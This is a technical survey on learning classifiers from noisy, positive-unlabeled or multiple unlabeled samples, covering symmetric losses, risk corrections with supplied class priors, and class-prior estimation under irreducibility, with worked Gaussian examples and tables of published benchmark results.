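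A symmetric loss, for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is a constant K, prevents this. γ then equals K for every item, so the extra term is K·(1 − θ + θ′)/2 for every classifier. The contaminated and clean risks therefore have the same minimizer, even if the models are restricted to a family such as straight lines. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson showed this for BER in 2015. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), is symmetric with K = 1, and in the Gaussian example it keeps the cut-off at 0 for any θ greater than θ′.

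Menon and colleagues' recipe avoids the problem differently, by requiring a flexible model. With unlimited data, such a model can learn the exact probability of a positive label using the logistic or squared loss. In the Gaussian example with clean labels and samples of equal size, the log-odds of a positive label are 2x, which a linear model can fit exactly. With PU data at π = 0.3, the log-odds still cross zero at x = 0 but level off at ln(1/0.3) ≈ 1.2 for large x, so a linear model can no longer fit them exactly.

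AUC training uses differences between two items' scores. For a general loss, the contaminated AUC risk contains extra terms for mislabeled pairs and for pairs from the same class. A symmetric loss makes all these terms constant. An earlier method for PU data used a convex, non-symmetric loss, so it had to estimate π to cancel them.

### The price of symmetry

Convex losses are easier to minimize, but the only convex symmetric losses that never go below zero are constants, which are useless for training. A symmetric loss satisfies ℓ(z) = K − ℓ(−z) for some constant K. If ℓ is convex, the right-hand side is concave, so ℓ is both and must be a straight line. Any sloping line eventually goes below zero. The "unhinged" loss, 1 − z, is such a line, and a model can lower it without limit by increasing its scores. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) proves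 that, under certain conditions, the multi-class version of this loss is likewise the only non-trivial convex symmetric loss.

Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama proposed a compromise, the barrier hinge loss:

ℓ(z) = max(−b(r + z) + r, b(z − r), r − z)

Between −r and r the loss is r − z, so ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = 2r. Outside that range it rises steeply on both sides, with a slope set by b. Even a correct prediction is penalized heavily if its score is too high, which keeps the scores in the range where the loss is symmetric. The loss is convex and never negative.

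They compared seven losses using a neural network with one hidden layer. The training data consisted of 500 items labeled positive, of which 65% were actually positive, and 500 labeled negative, of which 45% were actually positive, so θ − θ′ was only 0.2. The table shows BER on clean test data, averaged over 20 trials. The savage loss is bounded but not symmetric, so it tests whether boundedness alone is enough.

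| Dataset | Sigmoid | Unhinged | Barrier hinge | Logistic | Hinge | Squared | Savage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spambase | 19.1% | 15.9% | 17.7% | 27.4% | 25.3% | 30.5% | 26.4% |
| waveform | 14.6% | 12.9% | 13.9% | 24.2% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 26.8% |
| twonorm | 4.6% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 19.8% | 17.2% | 28.4% | 24.1% |
| mushroom | 5.6% | 8.9% | 6.6% | 18.7% | 15.5% | 27.8% | 20.5% |

The sigmoid, unhinged and barrier hinge losses did much better than the other four on every dataset. The results for AUC were similar. On spambase, these three reached between 0.860 and 0.909, and the others between 0.736 and 0.801. With clean training labels, all seven losses performed about equally well.

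The extra term probably doesn't fully explain such large gaps. The network had 500 hidden units, so with unlimited data it should have found nearly the right boundary with the logistic loss too. With only 1,000 items, it can also memorize wrong labels. On image data, performance with the non-symmetric losses fell as training continued. The sigmoid loss's AUC on CIFAR-10 also fell, but more slowly. Slower memorization may therefore explain some of the advantage of symmetric losses, and stopping training earlier might narrow the gap.

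The unhinged loss, which did best on three datasets in the table, failed badly at minimizing BER when the researchers trained deeper networks on images. They suspect it failed because it has no lower bound. The barrier hinge loss did well on images and didn't deteriorate with longer training.

Xie and colleagues try to reduce the harm from wrong labels in AUC training by leaving out the items labeled positive that have the lowest scores and the items labeled negative that have the highest. These items are the most likely to be mislabeled.

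A loss can tolerate wrong labels without being exactly symmetric. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) describes a broader family, the "asymmetric" losses, which includes the symmetric ones and tolerates wrong labels provided that correct labels dominate. PU data often break that condition, because most positives may be in the unlabeled sample and so be labeled "negative". The symmetric-loss results for BER and AUC require only that θ is greater than θ′.

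Symmetric losses have another drawback when the class prior shifts. None of them, including the sigmoid loss, yields posteriors, so someone who later learns π′ can't use the formula to move the threshold.

### Keywords and biased labels

In their 2021 overview, Charoenphakdee and colleagues describe a way to train a document classifier without labeling any documents by hand. The user supplies keywords for a topic. The method measures how similar each document is to the keywords and splits the collection at a chosen similarity. It then labels one part positive and the other negative, and trains a neural network to maximize AUC with the sigmoid loss. According to the theory, the split can be crude as long as the part labeled positive contains a higher proportion of positives than the other part, but a better split reduces the amount of data needed.

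They tested this on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions, with posts about baseball and hockey as the positives. The network reached an AUC of 0.964, compared with 0.968 for a random forest and 0.576 for a maximum-entropy classifier. On a second dataset of subjective and objective sentences, the network reached 0.881, higher than both other classifiers.

The network ranked documents in 20 Newsgroups well but classified them poorly with a default threshold. Its accuracy was 68.4%, while labeling every document negative would have been about 89% accurate. A threshold that flagged the true share of positives raised its accuracy to 96.5%. Setting that threshold requires the class prior, which cannot be determined from unlabeled documents alone. If the prior is unknown or likely to shift, Charoenphakdee and colleagues recommend measuring performance by BER or AUC.

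The guarantee doesn't strictly apply to this method. It assumes that the positives in both parts follow the same distribution, p+, but splitting documents by keywords puts the positives that resemble the keywords in one part and the rest in the other. Ranking documents by similarity to the keywords best separates the two parts, so a flexible enough network with enough data would learn to reproduce the original split. The good results must come partly from the network's failure to do that, for example because it picks up other words that tend to appear alongside the keywords.

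Known positives are often biased in the same way. In *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) give the example of blocklists, which mostly contain well-known kinds of malicious activity. They still use the sigmoid loss to remove π from AUC training, but they also require a confidence score for each labeled positive, which estimates the probability that an item with those features is positive. Such scores may already exist, for instance as severity levels of security alerts.

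Their method weights each labeled positive by

confidence / probability that an item like it has a label

The probability in the denominator can be estimated from the PU data. If the confidence is accurate, the ratio is 1 divided by the chance that a positive with those features gets a label. If blocklists include one kind of attack half as often as another, its examples therefore get twice the weight, and the weighted sample again represents all positives.

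The confidence scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. If they are systematically distorted, the weighted sample no longer follows p+. But if confidence always rises with the posterior, the items most overrepresented in the weighted sample, relative to the whole population, are still those with the highest posteriors, so the best ranking for AUC is the same. Kumagai and colleagues prove this and report that the method was effective on eight real datasets.

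## Learning from two unlabeled samples: three class priors must be supplied

Training on two contaminated samples requires no class priors if the goal is a low BER, but a low ordinary error rate requires three: the share of positives in each sample, θ and θ′, and the share in deployment, π′. In 2018 Lu and colleagues proved that these three priors are enough for any classifier and any loss, and that one unlabeled sample is not enough even when its share of positives is known.

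### Why one sample is not enough

Suppose the only data are unlabeled items, of which a share θ are positive. To train a classifier, we must estimate its error rate in deployment by averaging over these items. Each item contributes *b* to the average if the classifier flags it as positive and *a* if it doesn't. We want values of *a* and *b* that give the right error rate for every classifier.

Lu and colleagues show that there are none by trying three classifiers on a problem where the classes don't overlap. A classifier that flags everything has an error rate of 1 − π′, and its average is *b*, so *b* must be 1 − π′. A classifier that flags nothing has an error rate of π′, and its average is *a*, so *a* must be π′. A perfect classifier flags exactly the positives, so its average is θ·*b* + (1 − θ)·*a*. Its error rate is zero, which requires

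θ(1 − π′) + (1 − θ)π′ = 0

Neither term can be negative, so both would have to be zero, and that happens only when there is just one class.

The estimate fails because it depends only on how many items the classifier flags. When θ and π′ are both 0.3, a perfect classifier flags 30% of the items and has an error rate of 0%. A classifier that flags a random 30% has an error rate of 42%, but the formula gives 42% for both.

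The proof extends to bounded surrogate losses, and it holds even if we can choose θ to suit π′. It also rules out using a single unlabeled sample to choose between trained models. Clustering avoids the problem only by assuming that each cluster corresponds to one class.

### Two samples and four coefficients

A second sample with a different share of positives supplies the missing equation. Let F and F′ be the shares of the two samples that a classifier flags. As before, F = θ·TPR + (1 − θ)·FPR, and F′ is the same with θ′ in place of θ. Given θ and θ′, we can solve for the true and false positive rates, and π′ then turns them into an error rate. The same algebra works for a smooth loss. With E₁ and E₂ for averages over the two samples, the unlabeled-unlabeled (UU) risk is

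R(g) = *a*·E₁[ℓ(g(x))] + *b*·E₁[ℓ(−g(x))] + *c*·E₂[ℓ(−g(x))] + *d*·E₂[ℓ(g(x))]

The last column gives the coefficients for an example from the paper, in which θ = 0.9, θ′ = 0.4 and π′ = 0.3.

| Coefficient | What it weights, if the loss counts errors | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | unflagged items in the first sample | (1 − θ′)π′ / (θ − θ′) | 0.36 |
| *b* | flagged items in the first sample | −θ′(1 − π′) / (θ − θ′) | −0.56 |
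| *c* | flagged items in the second sample | θ(1 − π′) / (θ − θ′) | 1.26 |
| *d* | unflagged items in the second sample | −(1 − θ)π′ / (θ − θ′) | −0.06 |

The negative coefficients cancel penalties for correct decisions. Positives make up 0.9 of the first sample and 0.4 of the second, so the total penalty for flagging positives is −0.56 × 0.9 + 1.26 × 0.4 = 0. Negatives make up the remaining 0.1 and 0.6, so the total penalty for leaving them unflagged is 0.36 × 0.1 − 0.06 × 0.6 = 0.

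In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, the best cut-off for π′ = 0.3 is 0.42. It flags 65.38% of the first sample and 33.35% of the second. The four terms sum to 0.125 − 0.366 + 0.420 − 0.040 = 0.139, which is the true error rate of 13.9%.

If θ = 1 and θ′ = π, the UU risk becomes the shift-corrected PU risk from earlier.

### Why the samples can't reveal the deployment prior

The two samples and their priors determine what fractions of positives and negatives a classifier flags, but not the share of positives in deployment, π′. The classifier with the cut-off of 0.42 flags 65.38% of one sample and 33.35% of the other whatever π′ is, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help. If one of the samples comes from the deployment population, π′ equals that sample's prior and only two priors must be supplied.

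The samples don't determine θ and θ′ either. The data in the example would look the same if θ were 1, θ′ were 0, and "positive" meant whatever the first sample contains. Ruling this out requires an assumption about the two classes.

### Deep networks trained without labels

Lu and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets, turning each into a two-class problem. They drew two unlabeled samples of equal size and supplied all three priors. The table compares the method's test error with that of networks trained on true labels for either 10% or all of the data.

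| Dataset | π′ | UU, θ = 0.9 and θ′ = 0.1 | UU, θ = 0.8 and θ′ = 0.2 | 10% of labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 49% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 27% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 11.0% | 11.6% | 12.5% | 9.3% |

Training on two large unlabeled samples thus worked better than training on a tenth as many labeled examples. The labeled sets in the table had the same class prior as the test data. Shifting the prior of the small labeled set raised error on CIFAR-10 from 12.5% to as much as 18.6%.

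These samples are easy to tell apart, however. All four coefficients have θ − θ′ in the denominator, so sampling error grows as the two priors approach each other. *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) tested its own method on MNIST with 10,000 items per sample. Accuracy was 95.3% with priors of 0.2 and 0.8, and 84.3% with 0.4 and 0.6. It was close to chance when the priors differed by less than 0.05.

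### A training risk of minus 200%

Like the unbiased PU risk, the UU risk can fall below zero during training. Suppose a network memorizes which sample each item came from and flags all of the first sample and none of the second. Its estimated error rate is *b* + *d*, which is −200% when θ = 0.6, θ′ = 0.4 and π′ = 0.5.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Overfitting in Supervised Classification from Two Unlabeled Datasets*, trained networks with θ = 0.6 and θ′ = 0.4 and found that test error began to rise at about the point where the training risk became negative. This happened on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and with two losses, but not with a linear model. General regularization methods such as weight decay and dropout didn't prevent it.

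Their correction splits the risk into two parts:

loss on positives = *a*·E₁[ℓ(g(x))] + *d*·E₂[ℓ(g(x))]

loss on negatives = *c*·E₂[ℓ(−g(x))] + *b*·E₁[ℓ(−g(x))]

Neither part of the true risk can be negative. Non-negative PU learning corrects only the loss on negatives, because PU data include real positives, but with two unlabeled samples both parts need correcting. A negative part can be replaced with zero, but Lu and colleagues prefer to turn it into a positive penalty, for instance by taking its absolute value, so that training pushes the part back up. The corrected estimate is too high on average but converges to the true risk as the samples grow. Lu and colleagues report that the correction improved accuracy significantly.

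### When the supplied priors are wrong

In practice, someone has to estimate θ and θ′. In the 2018 paper, Lu and colleagues multiplied each by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 before training. Test error on MNIST with true priors of 0.9 and 0.1 stayed between 2.30% and 2.35%. The largest reported change was on CIFAR-10 with priors of 0.7 and 0.3, where error rose from 11.9% to 12.2%. They conclude that the method is robust enough to use "in the wild".

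That conclusion is too strong, because the test was easy to pass. They used the sigmoid loss, which is symmetric, and with any symmetric loss the four coefficients reduce to two weights. The method treats the first sample as positive and the second as negative, and weights their losses in the ratio

(θ′ + π′ − 2θ′π′) : (θ + π′ − 2θπ′)

When π′ is ½, both sides equal ½ whatever θ and θ′ are. Minimizing the risk is then the same as minimizing BER, so errors in θ and θ′ can't change the optimum. MNIST has 49% positives and CIFAR-10 has 60%, so both datasets were close to this special case.

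In the Gaussian example, supplying the wrong sample priors can do more harm when π′ is further from 0.5. Suppose the true sample priors are 0.9 and 0.4, but the operator supplies 0.8 and 0.5. With unlimited data, the error rate stays at 15.9% when π′ = 0.5, rises from 13.9% to 14.3% when π′ = 0.3, and rises from 4.0% to 7.6% when π′ = 0.05. In the last case, flagging nothing would give a lower error rate of 5%.

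The 2025 framework includes a similar test on MNIST, with priors overstated by 10% to 30%. Recall rose and precision fell, while accuracy and F1 changed little. This test has the same limitation, because about half of its images are positive too. The 2018 robustness test also did not include a wrong value of π′, the number that matters most for placing the threshold.

### Ordinary error or balanced error

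Ordinary error may not be the right target, since minimizing it requires three priors. Menon and colleagues' BER method only requires knowing which of the two samples has more positives. Lu and colleagues still prefer ordinary error when π′ isn't close to ½, because they consider it the more natural measure.

To compare the targets, they trained the same network twice, once with the true π′ and once with π′ fixed at 0.5, which amounts to minimizing BER. The table shows ordinary test error on the USPS handwritten digits at five deployment priors.

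| π′ | Trained for ordinary error | Trained for BER | Always choosing the larger class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7% | 8.6% | 10% |
| 30% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 30% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 50% |
| 70% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 30% |
| 90% | 6.2% | 18.3% | 10% |

Between 30% and 70% positives, it made almost no difference whether the network was trained for BER or for ordinary error. At 90%, the network trained for BER made nearly three times as many errors as the one trained for ordinary error, and did worse than labeling everything positive. But the comparison scores both networks by ordinary error and gives the true deployment prior π′ only to the one trained for ordinary error. It therefore shows how much BER training increases ordinary error when the deployment prior is known, but not whether ordinary error is the right metric to minimize.

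The 2020 paper says that BER methods "assume that the class prior is balanced". This is misleading, because balance matters only if one assumes that the classifier with the lowest BER also has the lowest ordinary error.

The better target depends on what the operator knows about π′. In the Gaussian example, the BER cut-off of 0 has an error rate of 15.9% at every deployment prior. An operator who knows that 5% of items will be positive can reduce the error rate to 4.0%, about a quarter of that.

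Knowing the share of positives roughly helps almost as much as knowing it exactly. If the operator guesses 10% and sets the cut-off to match, at 1.10, the error rate is 4.4% when the true share is 5% and 12.2% when it is 20%. This cut-off gives a lower error rate than the BER cut-off as long as the true share is below 27%.

For an operator with no idea of π′, the cut-off of 1.10 is risky, because its error rate would be 48.7% if 90% of items turned out to be positive. Since a classifier's error rate is linear in π′, its expected error rate depends only on the operator's average guess for π′. If that average is ½, the expected error rate equals BER, and the BER classifier is the best choice. So although BER training requires no value for π′, using it to keep mistakes down amounts to assuming that π′ is ½ on average.

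A low BER doesn't guarantee a tolerable error rate in the worst case, either. The Gaussian example is symmetric, so the cut-off of 0 has the same error rate on both classes. But a classifier that misses 2% of positives and flags 30% of negatives has a BER of only 16%, and it gets almost 30% of items wrong when positives are very rare.

Lu and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger for an operator who wants few mistakes and knows, even roughly, that one class is rare. BER is the better target for someone who can't say which class will be more common, or who considers a missed positive more harmful when positives are rarer.

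An operator may also know π′ but not θ and θ′. The operator can then train for AUC, which doesn't require θ or θ′, and flag the highest-scoring share π′ of the deployment items. In the Gaussian example with π′ = 0.3, this gives an error rate of 14.1%, which is 0.2 percentage points above the lowest possible.

The 2025 framework seems to avoid the choice of target, since its objective contains θ and θ′ but not π′. It compares the share of each sample that the classifier flags with the share that is actually positive, and penalizes the difference. A perfect classifier has no such differences and is the best one for every π′, but the theory assumes that a perfect classifier exists. When the classes overlap, a typical classifier flags too little of the first sample and too much of the second. If the samples count equally, the penalties then add up to

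(θ − F) + (F′ − θ′) = 2(θ − θ′)·BER

In the Gaussian example with priors of 0.9 and 0.4, the best cut-off for this objective is 0, so the method trains for BER.

### Many unlabeled samples

Unlabeled data often come in more than two groups. *Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets via Surrogate Set Classification* (Lu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of patients from several regions, where privacy rules may hide individual diagnoses but medical reports give each region's disease rate.

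Their method trains a network to predict which sample an item came from, a task for which every item has a correct label. Let θ_j be the share of positives in sample j, ρ_j that sample's share of all the training data, and η the posterior probability that an item is positive in the deployment population. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the item came from sample j is proportional to

ρ_j · [θ_j·η/π′ + (1 − θ_j)(1 − η)/(1 − π′)]

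The network outputs η, and a fixed final layer uses this formula to convert η into the probability that an item came from each sample. After training, one removes the final layer and classifies items with η above ½ as positive. With two equally large samples, θ = 0.9, θ′ = 0.4 and π′ = 0.3, an item with η = ½ has a 58.9% chance of having come from the first sample. The training risk can't become negative, because training is ordinary classification in which the labels correctly state which sample each item came from.

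An earlier method by Scott and Zhang paired the samples and combined the BER estimates from each pair. In tests with 10 and 50 samples, the new method usually had the lower error. Its advantage over Scott and Zhang's method was larger on the datasets with 70% and 80% positives, where BER and ordinary error differ more.

Dividing the same data into more samples didn't help. On MNIST, error was 2.4% with two samples and 2.8% with 1,000. Every additional sample is another mixture of p+ and p−, so it adds one more prior to supply and contains no information about π′.

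Lu and colleagues also added errors of up to 0.2 to the priors of 50 samples, and test error rose only slightly. They chose the direction of each error at random, so the errors could partly cancel. Priors that are all too low, such as disease rates underestimated in every region, would be a harder test.

### Knowing only which sample has more positives

Wu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision*, require only the order of two samples. A health agency may not know the disease rate in either of two regions but still be confident about which is higher. Their method estimates all the sample priors from there:

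1. Label every item in the sample with more positives as positive and every item in the other as negative.
2. Train a network on these labels for a short time. Networks tend to learn correct labels before they memorize wrong ones.
3. Keep the items whose labels the network finds most credible, as stand-ins for clean positives and clean negatives.
4. For each sample, estimate the largest share of it that could consist of items like the clean positives. Do the same with the clean negatives, subtract that result from 1, and average the two estimates.
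5. Train the final classifier with the estimated priors.

BER training already requires the order of the two samples, so the method requires no further input from the operator, but it does add assumptions about the data. The fourth step requires irreducibility in both directions, meaning that neither class is a mixture containing the other. The stand-ins must also resemble p+ and p−, although the selection favors easy cases. Too many easy positives among the stand-ins make the estimate based on positives too low, while too many easy negatives make the other estimate too high. Averaging the two estimates should cancel some of this bias.

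In tests with 10 samples whose priors ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, most versions of the method estimated the priors to within 2 to 5 percentage points on average. The final accuracy was almost the same as with the true priors, for example 86.9% against 87.1% on CIFAR-10. This range of priors was favorable because a sample with 90% positives is nearly clean.

Small errors in the sample priors did little harm in all these experiments, but large errors made the classifier useless in one case. When Wu and colleagues used an older estimator in the fourth step, the priors were off by an average of 30 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST, and accuracy fell from 94.3% to 70.6%. Labeling everything positive would have scored about 80%.

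The main experiments still supplied the true π′. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues estimated it along with the sample priors, which requires unlabeled items from the deployment population. With five samples, accuracy was within about 0.7 points of the accuracy obtained with the true priors. With 100 smaller samples, the gap reached 2 points on Kuzushiji-MNIST.

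## Recovering the training prior from positive and unlabeled data, and when it cannot be done

Most of the methods so far take the class prior π as given, although PU data alone don't determine it.

### Why many priors fit the same data

Suppose 30% of an unlabeled population is positive. Pick a third of those positives at random and call them negatives instead. The population now has 20% positives, and one in eight of its negatives looks exactly like a positive. The data haven't changed, because the known positives still follow p+ and the unlabeled items still follow p. The same relabeling works for any amount δ between 0 and π:

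p(x) = (π − δ)·p+(x) + (1 − π + δ)·q(x)

Here q, the distribution of the new "negatives", mixes p− and p+ in the ratio (1 − π) : δ.

PU data therefore never rule out a smaller prior, but they do rule out priors that are too large, because no region can contain more positives than items. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) calls the largest prior that fits the data, written π_max here, the "maximal proportion" of p+ in p. Nearly all methods for estimating the class prior estimate π_max, so they give the right answer only if π_max equals π.

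### Irreducibility and the smallest ratio

Estimating priors from two unlabeled samples required irreducibility in both directions, but with PU data one direction is enough. The negatives must be irreducible with respect to the positives, which means that p− is not a mixture β·p+ + (1 − β)·q for any distribution q and any β above 0. Blanchard, Lee and Scott introduced this condition in 2010 and showed that it makes π identifiable.

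For a region S of the feature space, let P(S), P+(S) and P−(S) be the shares of the population, the positives and the negatives that fall in it. Under irreducibility, π is the smallest value of P(S)/P+(S) over all regions that contain some positives. (Strictly, it is the infimum, which the ratio may approach without reaching.) To prove this, divide P(S) = π·P+(S) + (1 − π)·P−(S) by P+(S):

P(S)/P+(S) = π + (1 − π) × P−(S)/P+(S)

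The last term can't be negative, so the ratio is never below π. Let β be the infimum of P−(S)/P+(S), and suppose β is above 0. Then every region's share of the negatives is at least β times its share of the positives, so we could subtract β·p+ from p− without producing negative values and rescale the remainder into a distribution q. That would make p− a mixture containing p+, which contradicts irreducibility. So β is 0, and the infimum of P(S)/P+(S) is π.

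Without irreducibility, the infimum is still π_max, but π_max equals π + (1 − π)·β, which is too high an estimate of π. In *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023) give an equivalent condition that is easier to think about. Irreducibility holds exactly when some items have a probability of being positive that is arbitrarily close to 1, because the highest such probability is π/π_max.

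Bekker and Davis place irreducibility at the weak end of a scale of assumptions, each of which implies the next:

- **Separable classes.** No positive looks like any negative.
- **A purely positive region.** The classes may overlap, but some region contains a fixed share of the positives and no negatives. Theorists call it an anchor set.
- **Irreducibility.** Negatives need not be absent anywhere, but there must be regions where they are arbitrarily rare relative to positives.

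(Between the last two they put a version of the purely positive region that uses a function instead of a region.)

*Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) states that two normal distributions with different means satisfy irreducibility if the positives' variance is at least as large as the negatives'. Blanchard and colleagues reverse this condition in one sentence, but their worked example agrees with the correct version. If the positives follow N(+1,1) but the negatives have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, irreducibility fails because p−/p+ never falls below 0.257. With π = 0.3, the smallest ratio of unlabeled to positive density is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.257 = 0.48.

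### A prior that unlimited data get wrong

Mixing the two Gaussians gives a failure that we can follow exactly. Let 80% of positives follow N(+1,1) and 20% follow N(−1,1), and let the negatives have the opposite proportions. Suppose π = 0.6. Far to the right, almost every item comes from N(+1,1), so p−/p+ falls toward 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and no further. The smallest ratio is

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7

The unlabeled population is 56% N(+1,1) and 44% N(−1,1). A prior of 0.7 accounts for all of the N(+1,1) items and leaves 30% of the population as negatives that follow N(−1,1) exactly. This description of the data is simpler than the true one, and more data would only make the estimate of 0.7 more precise. The highest posterior probability of being positive is 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86, so even the item most likely to be positive has a 14% chance of being negative.

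Zhu and colleagues give three practical cases where irreducibility fails. A radiation detector used to find cesium also picks up background radiation, which covers a wider range of energies than the cesium does, so no energy reading is certain to come from cesium. In marketing, no combination of age, income and similar features guarantees that a customer will buy. In a health survey about smoking or partner violence, some people in every group hide the truth, so no one is certain to report it. An estimator that assumes irreducibility will overestimate the prior in all three cases.

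Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* that irreducibility is hard to check because there is no sample of negatives. Someone who knows the field can still ask whether any kind of item is certain to be positive.

### A prior that shows only in the tail

The plain two-Gaussian example is irreducible because p−/p+ equals e^(−2x), which falls to zero as x grows, but no region is purely positive. The table shows P(S)/P+(S) for regions S to the right of a cut-off t when π = 0.3. The last column is the standard error of the ratio with 1,000 known positives and 1,000 unlabeled items.

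| Cut-off t | Positives above t | Unlabeled items above t | Ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 36.3% | 0.432 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 16.6% | 0.332 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 4.9% | 0.306 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 0.7% | 0.301 | 0.130 |

Moving the cut-off to the right removes the bias but leaves fewer items to count. At the best cut-off for samples of this size, the typical error is about 3.6 percentage points. With 100 times as much data, it falls about fivefold, to about 0.7 points, whereas the error of most statistical estimates would fall tenfold.

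Convergence can be far slower than this. In the example where the ratio stops at 0.7, suppose one positive in a million has a marker that no negative has. The negatives are now irreducible, so the correct answer of 0.6 can in principle be recovered. But a sample of 1,000 known positives has a 99.9% chance of containing no marked item, and the data then look the same as before and still point to 0.7. If the marker is rarer still, even a million positives won't be enough. Irreducibility requires only that the ratio get down to π somewhere, however few positives are found there, so it can't guarantee any accuracy at a given sample size.

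*Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) reviews earlier theoretical results on this problem. The 2010 estimator by Blanchard, Lee and Scott searches over regions for the smallest ratio. It converges under irreducibility, but can do so arbitrarily slowly, and the search is too large to run. Scott showed in 2015 that if some region contains only positives, the estimator's error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

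### Estimators that use a classifier's scores

Elkan and Noto's 2008 method starts with a classifier that estimates the probability that a record is labeled. In one-sample data with randomly chosen labels, this probability is the posterior times the label frequency, the share of positives that are labeled. If the classes are separable, every positive has a posterior of 1, so the average score of held-out labeled positives is the label frequency. If 10% of all records are labeled and the average score is 0.4, the training prior π is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

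When the classes overlap, many positives have posteriors below 1, so the average score is too low and the estimate of π is too high. In the Gaussian example with π = 0.3, the average posterior among positives is 0.669, and the estimate converges to 0.3/0.669 ≈ 0.45.

Du Plessis and Sugiyama's 2014 method scales the curve p+ up or down to match p as closely as possible, measuring closeness by the Pearson divergence. It doesn't use a classifier, but with this divergence its estimate also converges to 0.45. Zhang and colleagues describe the later remedy, which penalizes any candidate prior that lifts the scaled curve above p.

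Menon and colleagues, among others, replaced the average score with the highest score. This doesn't require separable classes, because a single item with a posterior of 1 is enough to determine the label frequency. But the estimate then depends on the item whose score is most overestimated. If the highest score in the example should be 0.4 but one record gets 0.5 by mistake, the estimate of π drops from 0.25 to 0.20.

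TIcE, a method Bekker and Davis published in 2018, is less sensitive to individual items. It uses a decision tree to search for the group of items with the highest share of labels and takes that share as the label frequency.

### Kernel mean matching

Ramaswamy and colleagues considered it roundabout to estimate a probability for every item when the goal is a single number. Their method instead tries out candidate priors:

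1. Choose a candidate prior π̃ and work out what the negatives would have to look like, which is (p − π̃·p+)/(1 − π̃).
2. Measure the distance from this result to the nearest genuine distribution. Up to π_max the distance is zero. Above π_max, some region would have to contain a negative number of items, so the distance is positive.
3. Increase π̃ and return the value where the distance starts to climb.

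The method represents each sample by its average under a kernel, a function that measures how similar two items are. The distance in the second step then depends only on similarities between pairs of items, and a standard optimizer can compute it. In finite samples the distance rises slightly even below π_max, so the method finds the point where the slope of the distance passes a threshold. The KM2 version sets this threshold at 80% of the initial slope plus 20% of the final slope. Ramaswamy and colleagues chose this rule because it worked well in experiments.

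They prove that, with a suitable threshold, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the kernel can express a function that is as low as possible on all negatives but higher on some positives. Their estimators matched or beat the alternatives on five of six datasets with up to 3,200 items. Bekker and Davis report that KM2 and TIcE gave the most accurate estimates in a comparison on 11 datasets, but KM2 was so slow that they could run it only on small subsets.

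### The best-bin estimator

The best-bin estimator, from Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, computes the ratios in the Gaussian table, with a classifier's score in place of x. Part of the data trains a classifier to tell known positives from unlabeled items, and the classifier then scores the rest. For each threshold, the method divides the share of unlabeled items above it by the share of known positives above it, which estimates

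π + (1 − π) × FPR/TPR

Jain, White and Radivojac (2016) prove in *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* that reducing each item to one score loses no information about the class prior if the classifier ranks items correctly. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. Items with the same ideal score have the same density ratio, so the smallest value of p/p+ is the same for scores as for the original features.

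The smallest observed ratio is an unreliable estimate, because a threshold above every unlabeled item but below one known positive gives a ratio of 0. Garg and colleagues therefore add a margin for sampling error to each ratio and pick the threshold where the sum is smallest. The margin grows as fewer positives remain above the threshold. Their estimate is the ratio at the chosen threshold, without the margin. In the Gaussian example with 1,000 items in each sample and a 90% confidence level, the rule picks a threshold near 0.65 and gives an estimate of about 0.35. That choice is cautious, since a threshold of 1.3 would have had less bias and a smaller typical error.

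If some threshold has positives above it but no negatives (a "pure positive bin"), the error in the estimated prior shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. Otherwise the estimate is too high by up to (1 − π) × FPR/TPR at the best threshold, plus sampling error, where π is the true prior.

Garg and colleagues also combine the estimator with training in their method TEDⁿ. In each round, it estimates π, removes that share of the unlabeled items, starting with those the classifier scores as most positive, and trains the classifier with the rest as negatives. A better classifier has a purer top bin, which improves the next estimate.

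The table shows how many percentage points the estimates were from the true prior of 50%. DEDPUL and AlphaMax also work on a classifier's scores. DEDPUL compares the score densities of the two samples, and AlphaMax searches for the prior at which the likelihood of the data starts to fall.

| Task | TEDⁿ | Best bin | DEDPUL | AlphaMax | Elkan–Noto | KM2 | TIcE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five classes against five | 2.6 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 19.2 | 16.8 | 25.1 |
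| CIFAR-10, dogs against cats | 7.8 | 17.6 | 17.0 | 17 | 22.6 | 33.1 | 28.6 |
| MNIST, digits 0–4 against 5–9 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
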